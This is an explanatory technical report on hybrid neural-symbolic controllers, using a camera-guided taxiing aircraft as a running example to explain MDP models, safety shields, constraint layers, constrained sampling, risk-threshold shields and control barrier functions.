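# Hybrid Neural-Symbolic Controllers: Separating Learning from Hard Constraints, and How the Parts Fail Together

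## What a hybrid neural-symbolic controller is

A controller is a program or device that repeatedly chooses what a system does next. A thermostat, for example, reads the temperature and switches the heating on or off. A hybrid neural-symbolic controller splits this work between a neural module and a symbolic module. The neural module is a neural network, which learns its behaviour from examples. It turns raw data (images, text, records) into a description of the situation, a score or a proposed action. The symbolic module applies explicit rules, written as logic, equations or code, to the input it receives. Engineers usually split the work this way because they don't know how to write rules for reading a camera image, and they don't want a safety limit to depend on what a network happened to learn. The rules can also serve purposes other than safety. A bank could let a network score loan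 applicants and then apply a rule that every group must have the same approval rate.

### The running example: a taxiing aircraft

This report returns several times to an example that recurs in the research, an aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centreline of an airport taxiway. Boeing has been developing an experimental system for this, with a neural network called TaxiNet. TaxiNet takes a picture from a camera on the aircraft and returns two numbers, the distance from the centreline in metres and the angle to it in degrees (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023, *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*). To taxi safely, the aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline and never turn more than 35 degrees away from it, because it would be difficult to manoeuvre from a wider angle.

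For their analysis, Păsăreanu and colleagues divided both ranges into classes, with five for position (on the line, slightly left, far left, slightly right, far right) and three for heading (straight, pointing left, pointing right), which makes 15 combinations. The controller has three actions: go straight, turn left and turn right. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the task in a simulator, replacing the aircraft with a Turtlebot4, a small wheeled robot. They collected 5,500 simulated camera images from random spots on the taxiway and trained a new network on 60% of them. Without driving an aircraft, both groups measured how often their network misread its images, put those error rates into a mathematical model, and computed how often the modelled vehicle would leave the taxiway.

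The aircraft's true state is the class it is actually in. The state estimate is the class the neural module outputs, and the two can differ. Of 398 test images from the far-left position, TaxiNet classified 101 correctly and 152 as "on the line".

The interface is whatever passes between the modules. For the taxiing aircraft, it can be as little as two labels, a position and a heading. *Embodied Neuro-symbolic AI* (Wickramarachchi, Francis and Oltramari, 2026) sketches a much more detailed interface for a factory robot that fastens screws. The neural module passes on a list of facts, each with its source and a confidence value: this screw has an M3 thread (vision model, 0.70), this hole has an M3 thread (design files, 1.00), the part is aluminium (stored product data, 1.00). The symbolic module then checks that the screw and hole match, and looks up the maximum torque the hole can take, 0.6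 newton metres. The check that the screw fits relies on a guess from an image, at 70% confidence, but in the rule base it looks as certain as the torque limit, which relies entirely on stored data.

The torque limit is a hard constraint, a condition that every output must satisfy. A soft constraint only adds a penalty when the system breaks it. For example, an engineer could train the taxiing network with a reward that falls with every metre from the line. The trained network would then mostly stay close to the line, but it might still drift away whenever another part of the reward outweighed the penalty.

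### One decision, step by step

Suppose the robot is far to the left of the line, facing straight ahead. Its controller has a learned policy (a network that picks actions), a perception network, and a rule module.

1. The camera takes an image of 240 by 320 pixels.
2. The perception network computes a probability for each of the five positions and each of the three headings. The program keeps the most probable of each. The state estimate is "far left, straight", which happens to be correct.
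3. The policy outputs a proposed action. Say it is "turn left", a mistake.
4. The rule module looks up the estimated state. A left turn from there leads off the taxiway, so the module blocks it and substitutes "turn right".
5. The robot executes the command, though not always faithfully. In the model of Scarbro and colleagues the chosen action takes effect with probability 0.9, and each of the other two happens instead with probability 0.05, to stand for wind or faulty actuators. This time the robot does turn right, and ends up slightly left of the line, pointing right.
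6. The camera takes a new image, with the line in a different place, and the cycle starts again.

The whole cycle is the closed loop: actions change the world, and so change what the system perceives next, which means errors can compound. TaxiNet read the position correctly in 84% of the test images taken on the line, but in only 25% of those from the far left and 36% of those from the far right. Păsăreanu and colleagues attribute this to training mainly on scenes in which the plane follows the centreline. An aircraft that drifts off the line therefore gets closer to the positions where its network is least accurate. An accuracy figure averaged over a fixed set of test images does not capture this effect, because the controller's actions do not change which images come next.

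### Two ways to divide the work

In one common arrangement the network perceives and the rules decide. Păsăreanu and colleagues modelled the taxiing aircraft this way, with a controller small enough to print in full:

| Estimated position | Pointing left | Straight | Pointing right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left of the line (slightly or far) | turn right | turn right | go straight |
| On the line | turn right | go straight | turn left |
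| Right of the line (slightly or far) | go straight | turn left | turn left |

Anyone can check these nine rules by eye, and with correct input they steer the aircraft back to the line. But they can give the wrong command when TaxiNet misreads the aircraft's position or heading. TaxiNet mistook "far right" for "on the line" in 24% of test images, and "pointing right" for "straight" in 38%. If the two errors are independent, as the model assumes, TaxiNet makes both about 9% of the time when the aircraft is far to the right and pointing right. The table then gives "go straight", which would be correct if the aircraft were on the line and pointing straight, and the aircraft leaves the taxiway. Adding the other misreadings that lead to a wrong command brings the chance of failure in that single step to about 20%, even though none of the rules is faulty.

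In the other arrangement, the network proposes an action and the rules check it, as in the six steps above. The best-known form is the shield, a symbolic module that maps each state to the set of allowed actions and blocks or replaces the rest. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced shields to reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In the paper, the shield either comes before the learner and gives it a list of safe actions to choose from, or comes after the learner and corrects any chosen action that would break the specification.

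A shield whose rules only check proposed actions still depends on perception, because whether "turn left" is safe depends on where the aircraft is. The software described in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) requires the user to supply a translation function that maps each observation to a state of the shield's model. In the paper's demonstration grid worlds, this function can simply read off the agent's coordinates. With a camera, it has to interpret an image, which in practice requires another neural network. A shielded, camera-guided taxiing robot with a learned policy therefore contains two learned parts, and the shield approves actions based on the state that the translation network outputs.

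How much the shield should be told is still an open design question. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) keeps the same taxiing task and compares shields that receive a single best estimate with one that receives a set of possible states. (A POMDP is a decision model in which the controller cannot observe the state directly.)

### The taxiway as a Markov decision process

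Most of this research describes the world as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of a set of states $S$, a starting state, a set of actions $A$, and a function $P(s, a, s')$ that gives the probability of landing in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and action. For the taxiing robot, $S$ contains the 15 combinations of position and heading plus the failure states (off the taxiway, or turned too far), $A$ contains the three actions, and the robot starts on the line, facing straight ahead.

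Here is one corner of $P$, worked out from the model of Scarbro and colleagues for a robot that is far left and facing straight:

| Chosen action | Off the taxiway | Stays far left, straight | Slightly left, pointing right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Go straight | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Turn right | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

Going straight and turning right carry the same immediate risk of 5%. But a robot that keeps going straight here runs that risk at every step, while a right turn starts it on the way back to the centre, where no single slip can end the run. A useful safety rule therefore usually has to account for risks several steps ahead, which is why the rules in a shield are normally computed from the whole MDP.

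A policy specifies which action to take in each state. Once the policy is fixed, only probabilities determine what happens in the model, so software can compute the chance of failure within, say, 30 steps.

A plain MDP assumes that the controller knows the state. Scarbro and colleagues drop that assumption by enlarging the state to a triple of true state, camera image and state estimate. The robot moves according to the true state, but the shield can use only the estimate.

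### Where the pattern sits in neurosymbolic AI

Neurosymbolic AI is the wider field that combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning. In *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, Mättas, Järv and Tammet define it fairly narrowly, counting a method only if it has explicit symbols with defined operations on them and those operations take a direct part in training or in producing the output. This definition includes shields, which the survey classifies as enforcement at the time of use, and rules that act on a network's labels, but excludes a language model that only looks things up with a search tool.

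Rule-based programs and learning networks developed separately, but by the late 1980s researchers were trying to combine them. Shields come from a different field, formal methods, the branch of computer science concerned with proving properties of programs. Roderick Bloem and others proposed attaching a shield to a running system to enforce safety, and in 2017 Alshiekh and colleagues, including Bloem, adapted the idea to learning systems.

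*The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to compare such designs on five-step scales for reasoning, assurances, interfacing and learning. Reasoning runs from implicit pattern matching inside a network to formal logic. Assurances run from "requires external validation" to "verified by design". Interfacing covers the representations that carry information between the parts of a system and its users, and runs from raw network activations to pure symbols. Learning runs from systems that keep revising both networks and knowledge to systems that learn nothing. The scales are qualitative and do not yet have measurements attached.

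A hybrid controller is awkward to plot as a single point, because its modules sit near opposite ends:

| Dimension | Perception network | Rule module |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | implicit pattern matching | explicit symbolic rules, or formal logic for a computed shield |
| Assurances | requires external validation | verified after the fact or by design, for the states it receives |
| Learning | from data only | none |

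On interfacing, the taxiing controller belongs at the structured symbolic step because a pair of labels with agreed meanings passes between its modules. The screw-fastening design is slightly nearer the middle because it mixes symbols with confidence values. It also differs from the table on learning. After repeated faults with a certain screw and material, the system could lower its own torque limit from 0.60 to 0.55 newton metres if an expert approved.

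Treating the hybrid as an average of its two modules would mislead most about assurances. A proof about the rule module covers the states it receives, but there is no proof that the network supplies the right states. Chiatti and colleagues see the same weakness in industrial AI generally, where teams design and optimise modules independently and then connect them with ordinary code. This speeds up development, but the resulting pipelines have no formal guarantee on their overall behaviour, and errors spread from one module to the next.

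## Deciding what to learn and what to fix by rule

A designer might split a controller into a neural module and a symbolic one for several reasons, but each reason is open to an objection that limits the benefit.

### Arguments for the split, and their limits

One reason to use fixed rules is that engineers can verify them. The taxiing controller has nine rules, so an engineer can check every one against a model of how the aircraft moves. Nobody can do this for a large network. VNN-COMP is a yearly competition between programs that try to prove properties of neural networks. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, call verifying neural networks an open problem, while verification of traditionally designed systems has a long and successful record. A typical task is narrow, such as proving that no pixel change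 below some threshold alters a network's answer for one image of a handwritten digit. For the taxiing aircraft, an engineer would want to prove that the network reads the position correctly in every picture the camera could take from the far left. No one has a formula for that set of pictures, so even a perfect verifier could not check this property.

However, the proof about the rules assumes that the aircraft moves as the model predicts and that the state estimate is correct. TaxiNet's estimates are often wrong when the aircraft is far from the line. Similarly, Chiatti and colleagues point out that when networks have physical laws built into their structure, their guarantees weaken if the assumed physics is wrong or incomplete.

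Another reason is that training data contains few examples of rare dangers. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroStrata*, a design proposal for autonomous vehicles and similar machines, note that perception modules often fail when the input departs from the training data. A rule needs no examples. Li, Alim and Azizan (2025), in *HardFlow*, ran an experiment that shows how much this can matter. They trained a model on demonstrations of a simulated robot arm weaving around six pillars to reach a target, then added obstacles that blocked many of the demonstrated routes. The model alone avoided a collision in 3 of 50 trials. When they imposed the obstacles as hard constraints on its plans, it avoided one in all 50. (Fifty clean trials are still compatible with a true collision rate of almost 6%.)

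But someone had to supply the positions of the new obstacles. A rule covers only the dangers its author thought of, and the author may overlook the same rare cases as the people who collected the data. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (2026), Belle and Marcus, who strongly favour hybrid designs, concede that formal methods may also miss harms that can't be quantified. Rules therefore help most with dangers that are rare but easy to describe, like leaving a taxiway.

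Rules are also easier to read and change. An engineer can lower a torque limit by editing one number, but to make a network use less torque, they have to retrain it and then test what else changed. Writing rules takes expert time, but language models can now do some of this work. In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked several models to turn written descriptions into logical formulas for 18 tasks. The largest of the three models they carried through to full predictors, gpt-oss-120b, produced a usable formula every time, and 16 were equivalent to the expert's. The smallest, qwen3-8b, failed on seven. People can inspect and correct such formulas much more easily than a network's weights.

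However, Bortolotti and colleagues gave the language models a complete list of variables with their meanings, because finding the right symbols in the data is a separate and difficult problem. In a controller, the neural module has to supply those symbols. Anyone can understand "if the light is red, stop", but the rule doesn't show what the network counts as a red light. Anyone auditing the rules therefore also has to test the network.

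Maintenance is a further reason. Chiatti and colleagues observe that mature commercial products typically combine learned components with ordinary code, partly because modular products are more economical to maintain. A team can install a better perception network and leave the rules alone. This can backfire. *Fixes That Fail* (2021) describes cases in which improving one model makes the whole system worse, because the next model in the chain can't make good use of the improved output. In that work the next model is itself a learned one, but fixed rules can have a similar problem. The taxiing controller's table gives the same command for "slightly left" and "far left", so confusing the two is harmless. Confusing "far left" with "on the line" is dangerous. Here are two invented networks, both looking at images from the far left:

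| Reported position | Old network | New network |
|---|---|---|
| Far left (correct) | 65% | 85% |
| Slightly left (harmless) | 30% | 0% |
| On the line (dangerous) | 5% | 15% |

The new network is much more accurate overall but makes the dangerous mistake three times as often. Before replacing a network, a team should compare how often the old and new networks make errors that change the command, as well as their overall accuracy.

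Strict rules can also reduce performance. Li and colleagues tested several methods on a simulated fluid-flow problem with limits on the flow. One method that treated the limits as penalties used 0.18 units of control energy on average but broke the limits in 78% of trials. Their own method never broke them and used 0.28 units. The methods differ in other ways, so the constraint may not explain the whole gap. In a maze task, enforcement also raised planning time from 0.08 to about 4 seconds, which is too slow for many robots.

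Chiatti and colleagues criticise separately optimised modules for lacking a formal guarantee for the whole system, which counts against the division itself. They propose replacing the connecting code with components that can take part in training. For example, a differentiable reasoner, which is a rule module that can pass error signals back to the network, could replace a script that corrects the network's output. They also concede that existing modular products work, and they hope to keep the engineering benefits of modularity. Joint training is a reasonable goal, but it doesn't provide the missing guarantee by itself, because much depends on where the constraint is placed.

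### Where to put a constraint

*DiffSlack* (2026) distinguishes between handling constraints with penalties during training, with layers inside the network, and with filters after prediction. With generative models, engineers can also build constraints into sampling, the series of steps that turns random noise into an output.

Suppose a network looks at a road scene and outputs two probabilities: 0.7 that the light is red and 0.6 that the car should drive on. The rule forbids "red" and "drive" together. If the two are independent, the four combinations have these probabilities:

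| Combination | Network alone | With a constraint layer |
|---|---|---|
| Red, drive (forbidden) | 0.42 | 0 |
| Red, stop | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Not red, drive | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Not red, stop | 0.12 | 0.21 |

A common **penalty in training** is the semantic loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the output obeys the rule. In the example it is $-\ln(1 - 0.42) \approx 0.54$, and training pushes it towards zero. Nothing checks the rule once training is over. Belle and Marcus warn that a trained network may not obey knowledge that engineers put into its training objective. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints* (2025) reports that violations persisted with a penalty in a model of a distillation process, and that a constraint layer removed them. The penalty in the example also falls if the network becomes less likely to report red lights,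 which is one way a reasoning shortcut (a wrong meaning learned for a symbol) can arise.

**A layer that makes forbidden outputs impossible.** The right-hand column of the table comes from a layer that sets the forbidden combination to zero and rescales the rest:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{q(y \mid x)\,c(y)}{Z}$$

Here $q$ is the network's probability for output $y$ given input $x$, $c(y)$ is 1 if $y$ obeys the rule and 0 otherwise, and $Z$ is the total probability of the allowed outputs (0.58 in the example). The most probable output changes from "red, drive" to "red, stop". Every output now obeys the rule, but the rule only relates the labels to each other. If the light is red but the network gives red a probability of just 0.3, the most probable output is "not red, drive", which obeys the rule even though the car runs the light.

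Mistakes in the rule can also reduce accuracy. One formula written by qwen3-8b allowed only 2% of the valid answers, and the predictor that used it lost 0.11 in F1, an accuracy score from 0 to 1. Formulas that were too loose did little damage, probably because the network had learned from its training data to avoid most invalid answers. It may not avoid them on unfamiliar data.

For numerical outputs, the equivalent is a projection layer, which replaces the network's output with the nearest allowed value. If the network outputs a torque of 0.72 newton metres and the limit is 0.60, the layer changes it to 0.60. *Pinet* (2025) describes a layer whose output always lies in an allowed set built from convex sets. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A range of torques is convex, but the free space around an obstacle isn't. *DisjunctiveNet* (2026)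 adds that most such methods handle continuous quantities and don't cover general logical rules.

**The sampling procedure.** HardFlow, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), works on flow-matching models, which turn random noise into an image or a motion plan in a series of small steps. Earlier methods often forced the unfinished sample to obey the constraint at every step. WebWire's *New method enables AI for safety-critical situations*, a September 2026 release from MIT, gives the reason for dropping this: users discard the intermediate samples, so only the final one has to comply. HardFlow repeats these operations:

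1. Take the step that the trained model would normally take.
2. Predict the finished sample $\bar{z}$ from there.
3. Find an allowed finished sample $z$ that has a low cost (a short path, for instance) and stays close to $\bar{z}$.
4. Move the unfinished sample to $t z + (1 - t)\,n$, where $n$ is the model's estimate of the original noise and $t$ rises from 0 to 1 during sampling.

At the last step $t$ equals 1, so the output is exactly $z$, which is allowed. Li and colleagues state this as a proposition that holds whenever at least one allowed sample exists. The result also depends on the optimiser in step 3 succeeding, which isn't certain for complicated constraints. HardFlow needs no retraining, and it can skip the early steps, where the predictions are poor.

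In the robot-arm task, adding penalties for collisions raised the share of safe trials from 6% to at most 18%. Enforcing the constraint at every step gave 46%, and enforcing it only in the later steps gave 76%. HardFlow reached 100% and found the shortest paths. That result also depends on step 3 keeping the plan close to what the model learned from demonstrations. When the researchers removed that part, only 10% of trials were safe. The constraint applies to the plan, which the arm may not be able to follow. Even the "hard" constraints contain a learned part, a simple model of the arm's motion that Li and colleagues fitted to the training data.

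**A separate check**, such as a shield or filter, inspects the network's output without changing the network. If the check works, no forbidden command reaches the motors, whichever network proposed it. Simple versions can go wrong, as the robot-arm task shows. Li and colleagues let the model finish a plan and then altered it to satisfy the constraints. The altered plans complied, but the arm couldn't reliably execute them, and only 4% of trials were safe. When they instead generated 64 plans, discarded those that broke a constraint and chose the best of the rest, 50% of trials were safe. These results are weak evidence against shields of the kind described earlier, which choose among actions the vehicle can perform. They do show that a late check is limited to the plans or commands the network produces, and sometimes none of these are acceptable.

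| Place | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty in training | Nothing about any single output | The trained network breaks the rule |
| Constraint layer | Every output obeys the rule as written | The network supplies wrong symbols |
| Sampling procedure | The final sample obeys the rule, if the optimiser finds an allowed one | The machine can't follow the plan |
| Separate check | No forbidden command passes, for the state reported | The report is wrong, or nothing is allowed |

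A designer can use several of these together. Training with a penalty, for example, should leave a later check with less to block.

### Closer integration: BlendRL

In a shielded controller, the rules have the final decision. Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *BlendRL*, take a different approach and mix the two modules' preferences. Their game-playing agents have a neural policy, which works from the pixels on the screen, and a logic policy, which works from a list of objects and their positions. Each gives every action a probability, and the agent combines them:

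$$\pi = \beta\,\pi_{\text{neural}} + (1 - \beta)\,\pi_{\text{logic}}$$

The weight $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1 and changes with the situation. The language model GPT-4o wrote the logic rules, and training then adjusted a weight for each one. The rules stay readable. For example, one rule for the game Kangaroo is to climb when the player is on a ladder.

The researchers tested BlendRL on three Atari games. On their scale, 0 corresponds to random play and 100 to a human player.

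| Game | PPO (network only) | NUDGE (logic only) | BlendRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 26.1 | 112.1 | 474.4 |
| Seaquest | 14.8 | −3.6 | 94.7 |
| Donkey Kong | 28.4 | 1.7 | 48.4 |

DQN, another network-only agent, scored 98.4 in Kangaroo and 61.3 in Seaquest, so BlendRL's lead over network-only agents is smaller than the comparison with PPO suggests. The BlendRL paper also tested the agents on versions of the games without the enemies or barrels, which should be easier. PPO scored zero in all three, while BlendRL still collected points, though its results varied widely between runs. These results support joint training as a way to get capable agents that cope with change. They reveal little about how BlendRL would perform with poor perception, because a separate extraction tool supplied the objects.

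BlendRL gives no hard guarantee. If the logic policy gives a dangerous action zero probability, the neural policy gives it 0.5, and $\beta$ is 0.8, the agent takes that action 40% of the time. In Kangaroo, the blending rules shift control towards the network when a monkey or a thrown coconut is near, and towards logic when nothing is around. This suits the game because dodging takes fine timing that the rules don't describe. A shield does the reverse, applying its rules mainly when danger is close. For a safety-critical machine, the natural compromise would be to let a blended policy propose actions and have a separate shield check them.

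### A procedure for assigning requirements

For each requirement, a designer can work through five steps:

1. Decide whether a single violation is unacceptable or only frequent ones.
2. Write the requirement as a condition on named quantities.
3. Identify where each quantity comes from (stored data, a direct measurement or a network) and how often it is wrong.
4. Decide whether the condition applies to one output, a sequence of actions or a whole group of decisions.
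5. Choose where to put the constraint, and decide which requirement gives way in a conflict.

**"Never leave the taxiway"** should be a hard constraint because one violation is unacceptable. The condition is easy to write as staying within 8 metres of the centreline. A network estimates that distance and is often wrong near the edges, so the designer has to allow for its errors. The condition covers a sequence of actions, because a vehicle can be on the taxiway now and have no safe way to stay there. This suggests a separate check computed from a model of the motion, which can also be kept if the network changes. However, the designer should revisit step 2, because in the taxiing model even the best action from the far left carries a 5% risk of leaving the taxiway. No rule can guarantee "never" from that position, so the designer should set a maximum probability of leaving within, say, 30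 steps.

Most of the requirement "drive smoothly" belongs in training, as a penalty on sudden changes of steering, because an occasional jerk is tolerable. Part of it may still be a hard constraint. Zheng and colleagues list smooth transitions between points on the planned path as one requirement and keeping the steering angle within physical limits as another. The steering limit is a simple range, which a projection layer can enforce exactly. Staying on the taxiway should take priority over smoothness. If both were hard constraints, a vehicle near the edge might need a sharp turn that the smoothness rule forbids, and the controller would have no allowed action.

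**"Treat applicants equally."** This rule can't pass step 2 until the bank defines "equally", which could mean equal approval rates, equal error rates or something else. A network can't make that choice. Suppose the bank chooses equal approval rates, known as demographic parity. Each applicant's group comes from the application record, so no perception network is involved. The condition applies to a whole set of decisions. Approving 30 of 100 applicants from one group and 60 of 200 from another satisfies it, and no single rejection can violate it on its own. Checking one applicant at a time therefore can't enforce the rule. The bank could add a penalty in training, which only brings the rates closer together, or adjust the approval cutoffs over a complete batch, which can make the rates equal apart from rounding and tied scores.

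## Building the module that enforces safety constraints

Engineers usually build the enforcing module in one of three ways. A shield suits a system with a finite list of states, such as the taxiing robot with its 15 combinations of position and heading. A barrier function suits quantities that vary continuously, such as distance and speed. The Simplex architecture suits a system that already has a simple, verified controller, which can take over when the learned one would be unsafe. A wrong state estimate can void any of the guarantees below, because they all assume that the module receives the true state.

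### Shields for absolute requirements

The shields of Alshiekh and colleagues enforce requirements that something must never happen. One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Each second, 1 to 2 litres flow in while the inlet valve is open, and up to 1 litre flows out whether the valve is open or closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear. A learning program is trained to save heating energy within those rules.

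The designer knows only the limits on the flows, so the software treats the problem as a game against an opponent who picks the worst flows within those limits. It starts with every state that breaks no rule. It then removes each state from which the opponent could force a violation whatever the valve does, and repeats this until no more states need removing. The shield allows exactly the actions that are certain to lead to a remaining state.

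For the tank, this game has 602 states. The resulting shield blocks opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds at 2 litres per second could add 6 litres. At 94 litres the tank has not overflowed, but opening the valve could make an overflow unavoidable. This kind of shield always allows at least one action in every remaining state, and it blocks an action only if that action could lead to a violation under the assumed limits. The guarantee would no longer apply if a burst pipe let in 5 litres per second.

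The same method fails for the taxiing robot, whose commands don't always take effect. An opponent who chose the worst outcome every time could always steer it off the taxiway, so the software would remove every state. The robot's shield has to limit the probability of harm instead.

### Shields with a risk threshold

Scarbro and colleagues build such a shield in four steps:

1. State the requirement as a set of bad states to avoid over a certain number of steps (five, for the robot).
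2. Model the motion as an MDP.
3. For each state $s$ and action $a$, compute $\sigma(s,a)$, the lowest achievable probability of later harm if the controller takes $a$ now.
4. Allow $a$ in state $s$ if $\sigma(s,a)$ is at or below a threshold $\lambda$.

In symbols, with a lookahead of $k$ steps,

$$\sigma(s,a) = \min_{\pi} \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s') \cdot \Pr\nolimits_{\pi}(\text{harm within } k \text{ steps from } s')$$

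Taking the minimum over policies $\pi$ assumes the safest possible behaviour after the current action. A model checker, a program that computes such probabilities exactly, can do this for all 45 state-action pairs.

Take the robot when it is far left and facing straight. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that it is out of danger once it gets back to "slightly left", and look only one step beyond the current one. The best action in the far-left state then carries a 5% risk, which gives:

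| Action | Harm in this step | Harm in the next step, acting safely | $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 0.90 | 0.05 × 0.05 | 0.903 |
| Go straight | 0.05 | 0.90 × 0.05 | 0.095 |
| Turn right | 0.05 | 0.05 × 0.05 | 0.053 |

With $\lambda = 0.1$, the shield blocks only the left turn. With $\lambda = 0.06$, it also blocks going straight. With $\lambda = 0.01$, it blocks every action and the robot gets stuck, so the system needs a fallback.

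The threshold also limits the risk of a whole run. Since $\sigma$ includes the chance of harm in the very next step, each allowed action gets through that step unharmed with probability at least $1-\lambda$. Over $n$ steps, this gives

$$\Pr(\text{harm within } n \text{ steps}) \le 1 - (1-\lambda)^n$$

Scarbro and colleagues prove this bound assuming that the system starts in a safe state and never reaches a stuck one. The bound grows quickly with the number of steps, so a threshold of 1% guarantees only that the risk over 30 steps stays below about 26%. In their experiments $\lambda$ ranged from 0.1 to 0.3, and even 0.1 gives a bound of 96% over 30 steps. A designer who wants a risk of at most 5% over 30 steps needs a $\lambda$ of about 0.0017, but the robot would then be stuck whenever it was far to the left.

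The true risk is often much lower than the bound because most policies don't take the most dangerous allowed action every time, but some do. In the simplified model above, a policy that always goes straight passes the check at $\lambda = 0.1$ on every step. Starting from the far left, it has about a 48% probability of leaving the taxiway within 30 steps. Each check assumed that the robot would turn back to the centre afterwards, but it never did. A longer lookahead doesn't solve this, since every check would still make the same assumption, and $k$ does not appear in the bound. For a model this small, it is better to have the model checker compute the worst case over all the policies that the shield permits.

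### Relative thresholds and the impossibility result

Many probabilistic shields instead use a relative threshold, blocking an action if it is riskier than the safest one available in the same state by more than some factor. The safest action always passes, so the shield never blocks every action. However, even the safest action may be very dangerous, and small increases in risk can add up.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives a short example. An agent passes through three states, the last of which carries an unavoidable 10% risk of harm. In each of the first two, it can either move on safely or take an action that causes harm 10% of the time. The lowest achievable risk is therefore 10% in every state, and taking the risky action once raises it to 19% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19). Because the shield assesses each state without counting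 the risks already taken, one that tolerates up to twice the minimum will allow the risky action in both states, which brings the total risk to 27%. With ten such choices before the final state, the total would be 69%.

Heck and colleagues tested a variant that allows risk to increase by a fixed amount rather than by a factor. One agent, which managed the power use of a battery-driven device, reached a bad state 48% of the time without a shield. The shield allowed all its actions, and the figure stayed at 48%, even when the requirement was 1%.

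An ideal shield would make every policy meet the risk limit and never interfere with a policy that already meets it. Alshiekh and colleagues achieved both for absolute requirements, but Heck and colleagues prove that this is impossible in general when the limit is strictly between 0 and 1. In their five-state counterexample, suppose the limit is 50%. A coin toss sends the agent to room A or room B, and each room has one harmless action and one that certainly causes harm.

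- A policy that does the harmful thing only in room A has a total risk of 50%, so the shield must leave it alone.
- The same is true of a policy that does the harmful thing only in room B.
- The shield must therefore allow the harmful action in both rooms. A policy that takes it in both then causes harm every time.

The shield can't tell these policies apart when it has to decide. In room A, that would require information about what the agent would have done in room B, but the shield observes only the path the agent took.

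A designer therefore has to decide where to use the permitted risk, for instance by allowing the harmful action in room A and never in room B. Heck and colleagues call a safe shield saturated if it can't allow any more policies without becoming unsafe. To get close to saturation, they start with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then go through a log of what the agent tried to do. They add each logged action, together with the history that led up to it, to the allowed set if the worst-case total risk stays within the limit.

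For a drone-delivery agent with a 20% risk limit, a classical shield allowed 21% of the agent's choices. The constructed shield allowed 66%, at a risk of exactly 20%, while a version that ignored the history allowed only 24%. Most of the test models needed about 40,000 construction steps to get close to their best result, and the drone-delivery model needed more. The shield can also learn during operation, but only between runs. If it updated mid-run, it could allow the harmful action in room A on runs that go to A and in room B on runs that go to B, which would bring back the original problem.

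These shields need a complete MDP with correct probabilities, and the largest test model had about 87,000 states. The classical shield is still the better choice for a system with a simple absolute requirement, because it offers both properties with little overhead.

### Barrier functions

A car's distance and speed vary continuously, so engineers can't check every state individually. They can instead look for a barrier function $h$ of the state that is non-negative where the system is safe, and make sure the controller keeps $h$ from falling below zero.

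Suppose that a car drives at speed $v$ towards a stationary obstacle at distance $d$, and that its brakes can slow it by $a$ metres per second every second. Full braking stops it after $v/a$ seconds. Its average speed during that time is $v/2$, so it travels $v^2/(2a)$ metres. The car can still stop in time as long as the distance is at least that long, which gives the barrier function

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

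At 15 m/s (54 km/h) with braking of 6 m/s², the stopping distance is 225/12 = 18.75 metres. Using $h = d$ would not work, because the distance is still positive just before a crash, when braking can no longer prevent it. A barrier function must account for what the machine can physically do. The overview *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) has a section on these limits.

The filter then has to turn $h \ge 0$ into a restriction on the next command. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, use a condition on how fast $h$ may fall, which in its simplest form is

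$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant the designer picks. Far from danger, $h$ is large and may fall quickly. As $h$ approaches zero, the rate at which it may fall does too, so $h$ never becomes negative. Some earlier methods didn't let $h$ fall at all, which would prevent a car from approaching any object, even one a kilometre away.

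For the car, let $u$ be the commanded acceleration, with negative values for braking. The distance shrinks at rate $v$ and the speed changes at rate $u$, so $\dot h = -v - vu/a$. Putting this into the condition and solving for $u$ gives

$$u \le a\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right)$$

Suppose that a learned policy proposes to speed up by 1 m/s² while the car is doing 15 m/s. With $\alpha = 1$ per second, the filter acts as follows:

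| Distance (m) | $h$ (m) | Highest allowed $u$ (m/s²) | Executed $u$ (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 21.25 | +2.5 | +1.0 (unchanged) |
| 30 | 11.25 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| 25 | 6.25 | −3.5 | −3.5 |
| 18.75 | 0 | −6.0 | −6.0 |

The filter leaves a command unchanged if it is within the limit and otherwise lowers it to the limit, which is the smallest change that satisfies the condition. A smaller $\alpha$ makes the filter intervene earlier. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the car would already have to brake at 3.75 m/s² when it was 30 metres away.

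The guarantee holds only if the car can brake at $a$ or harder. On a wet road where the brakes manage only 3 m/s², a car travelling at 15 m/s needs 37.5 metres to stop. If it starts braking fully 18.75 metres from the obstacle, it will hit the obstacle at about 10.6 m/s, even though the filter worked as designed.

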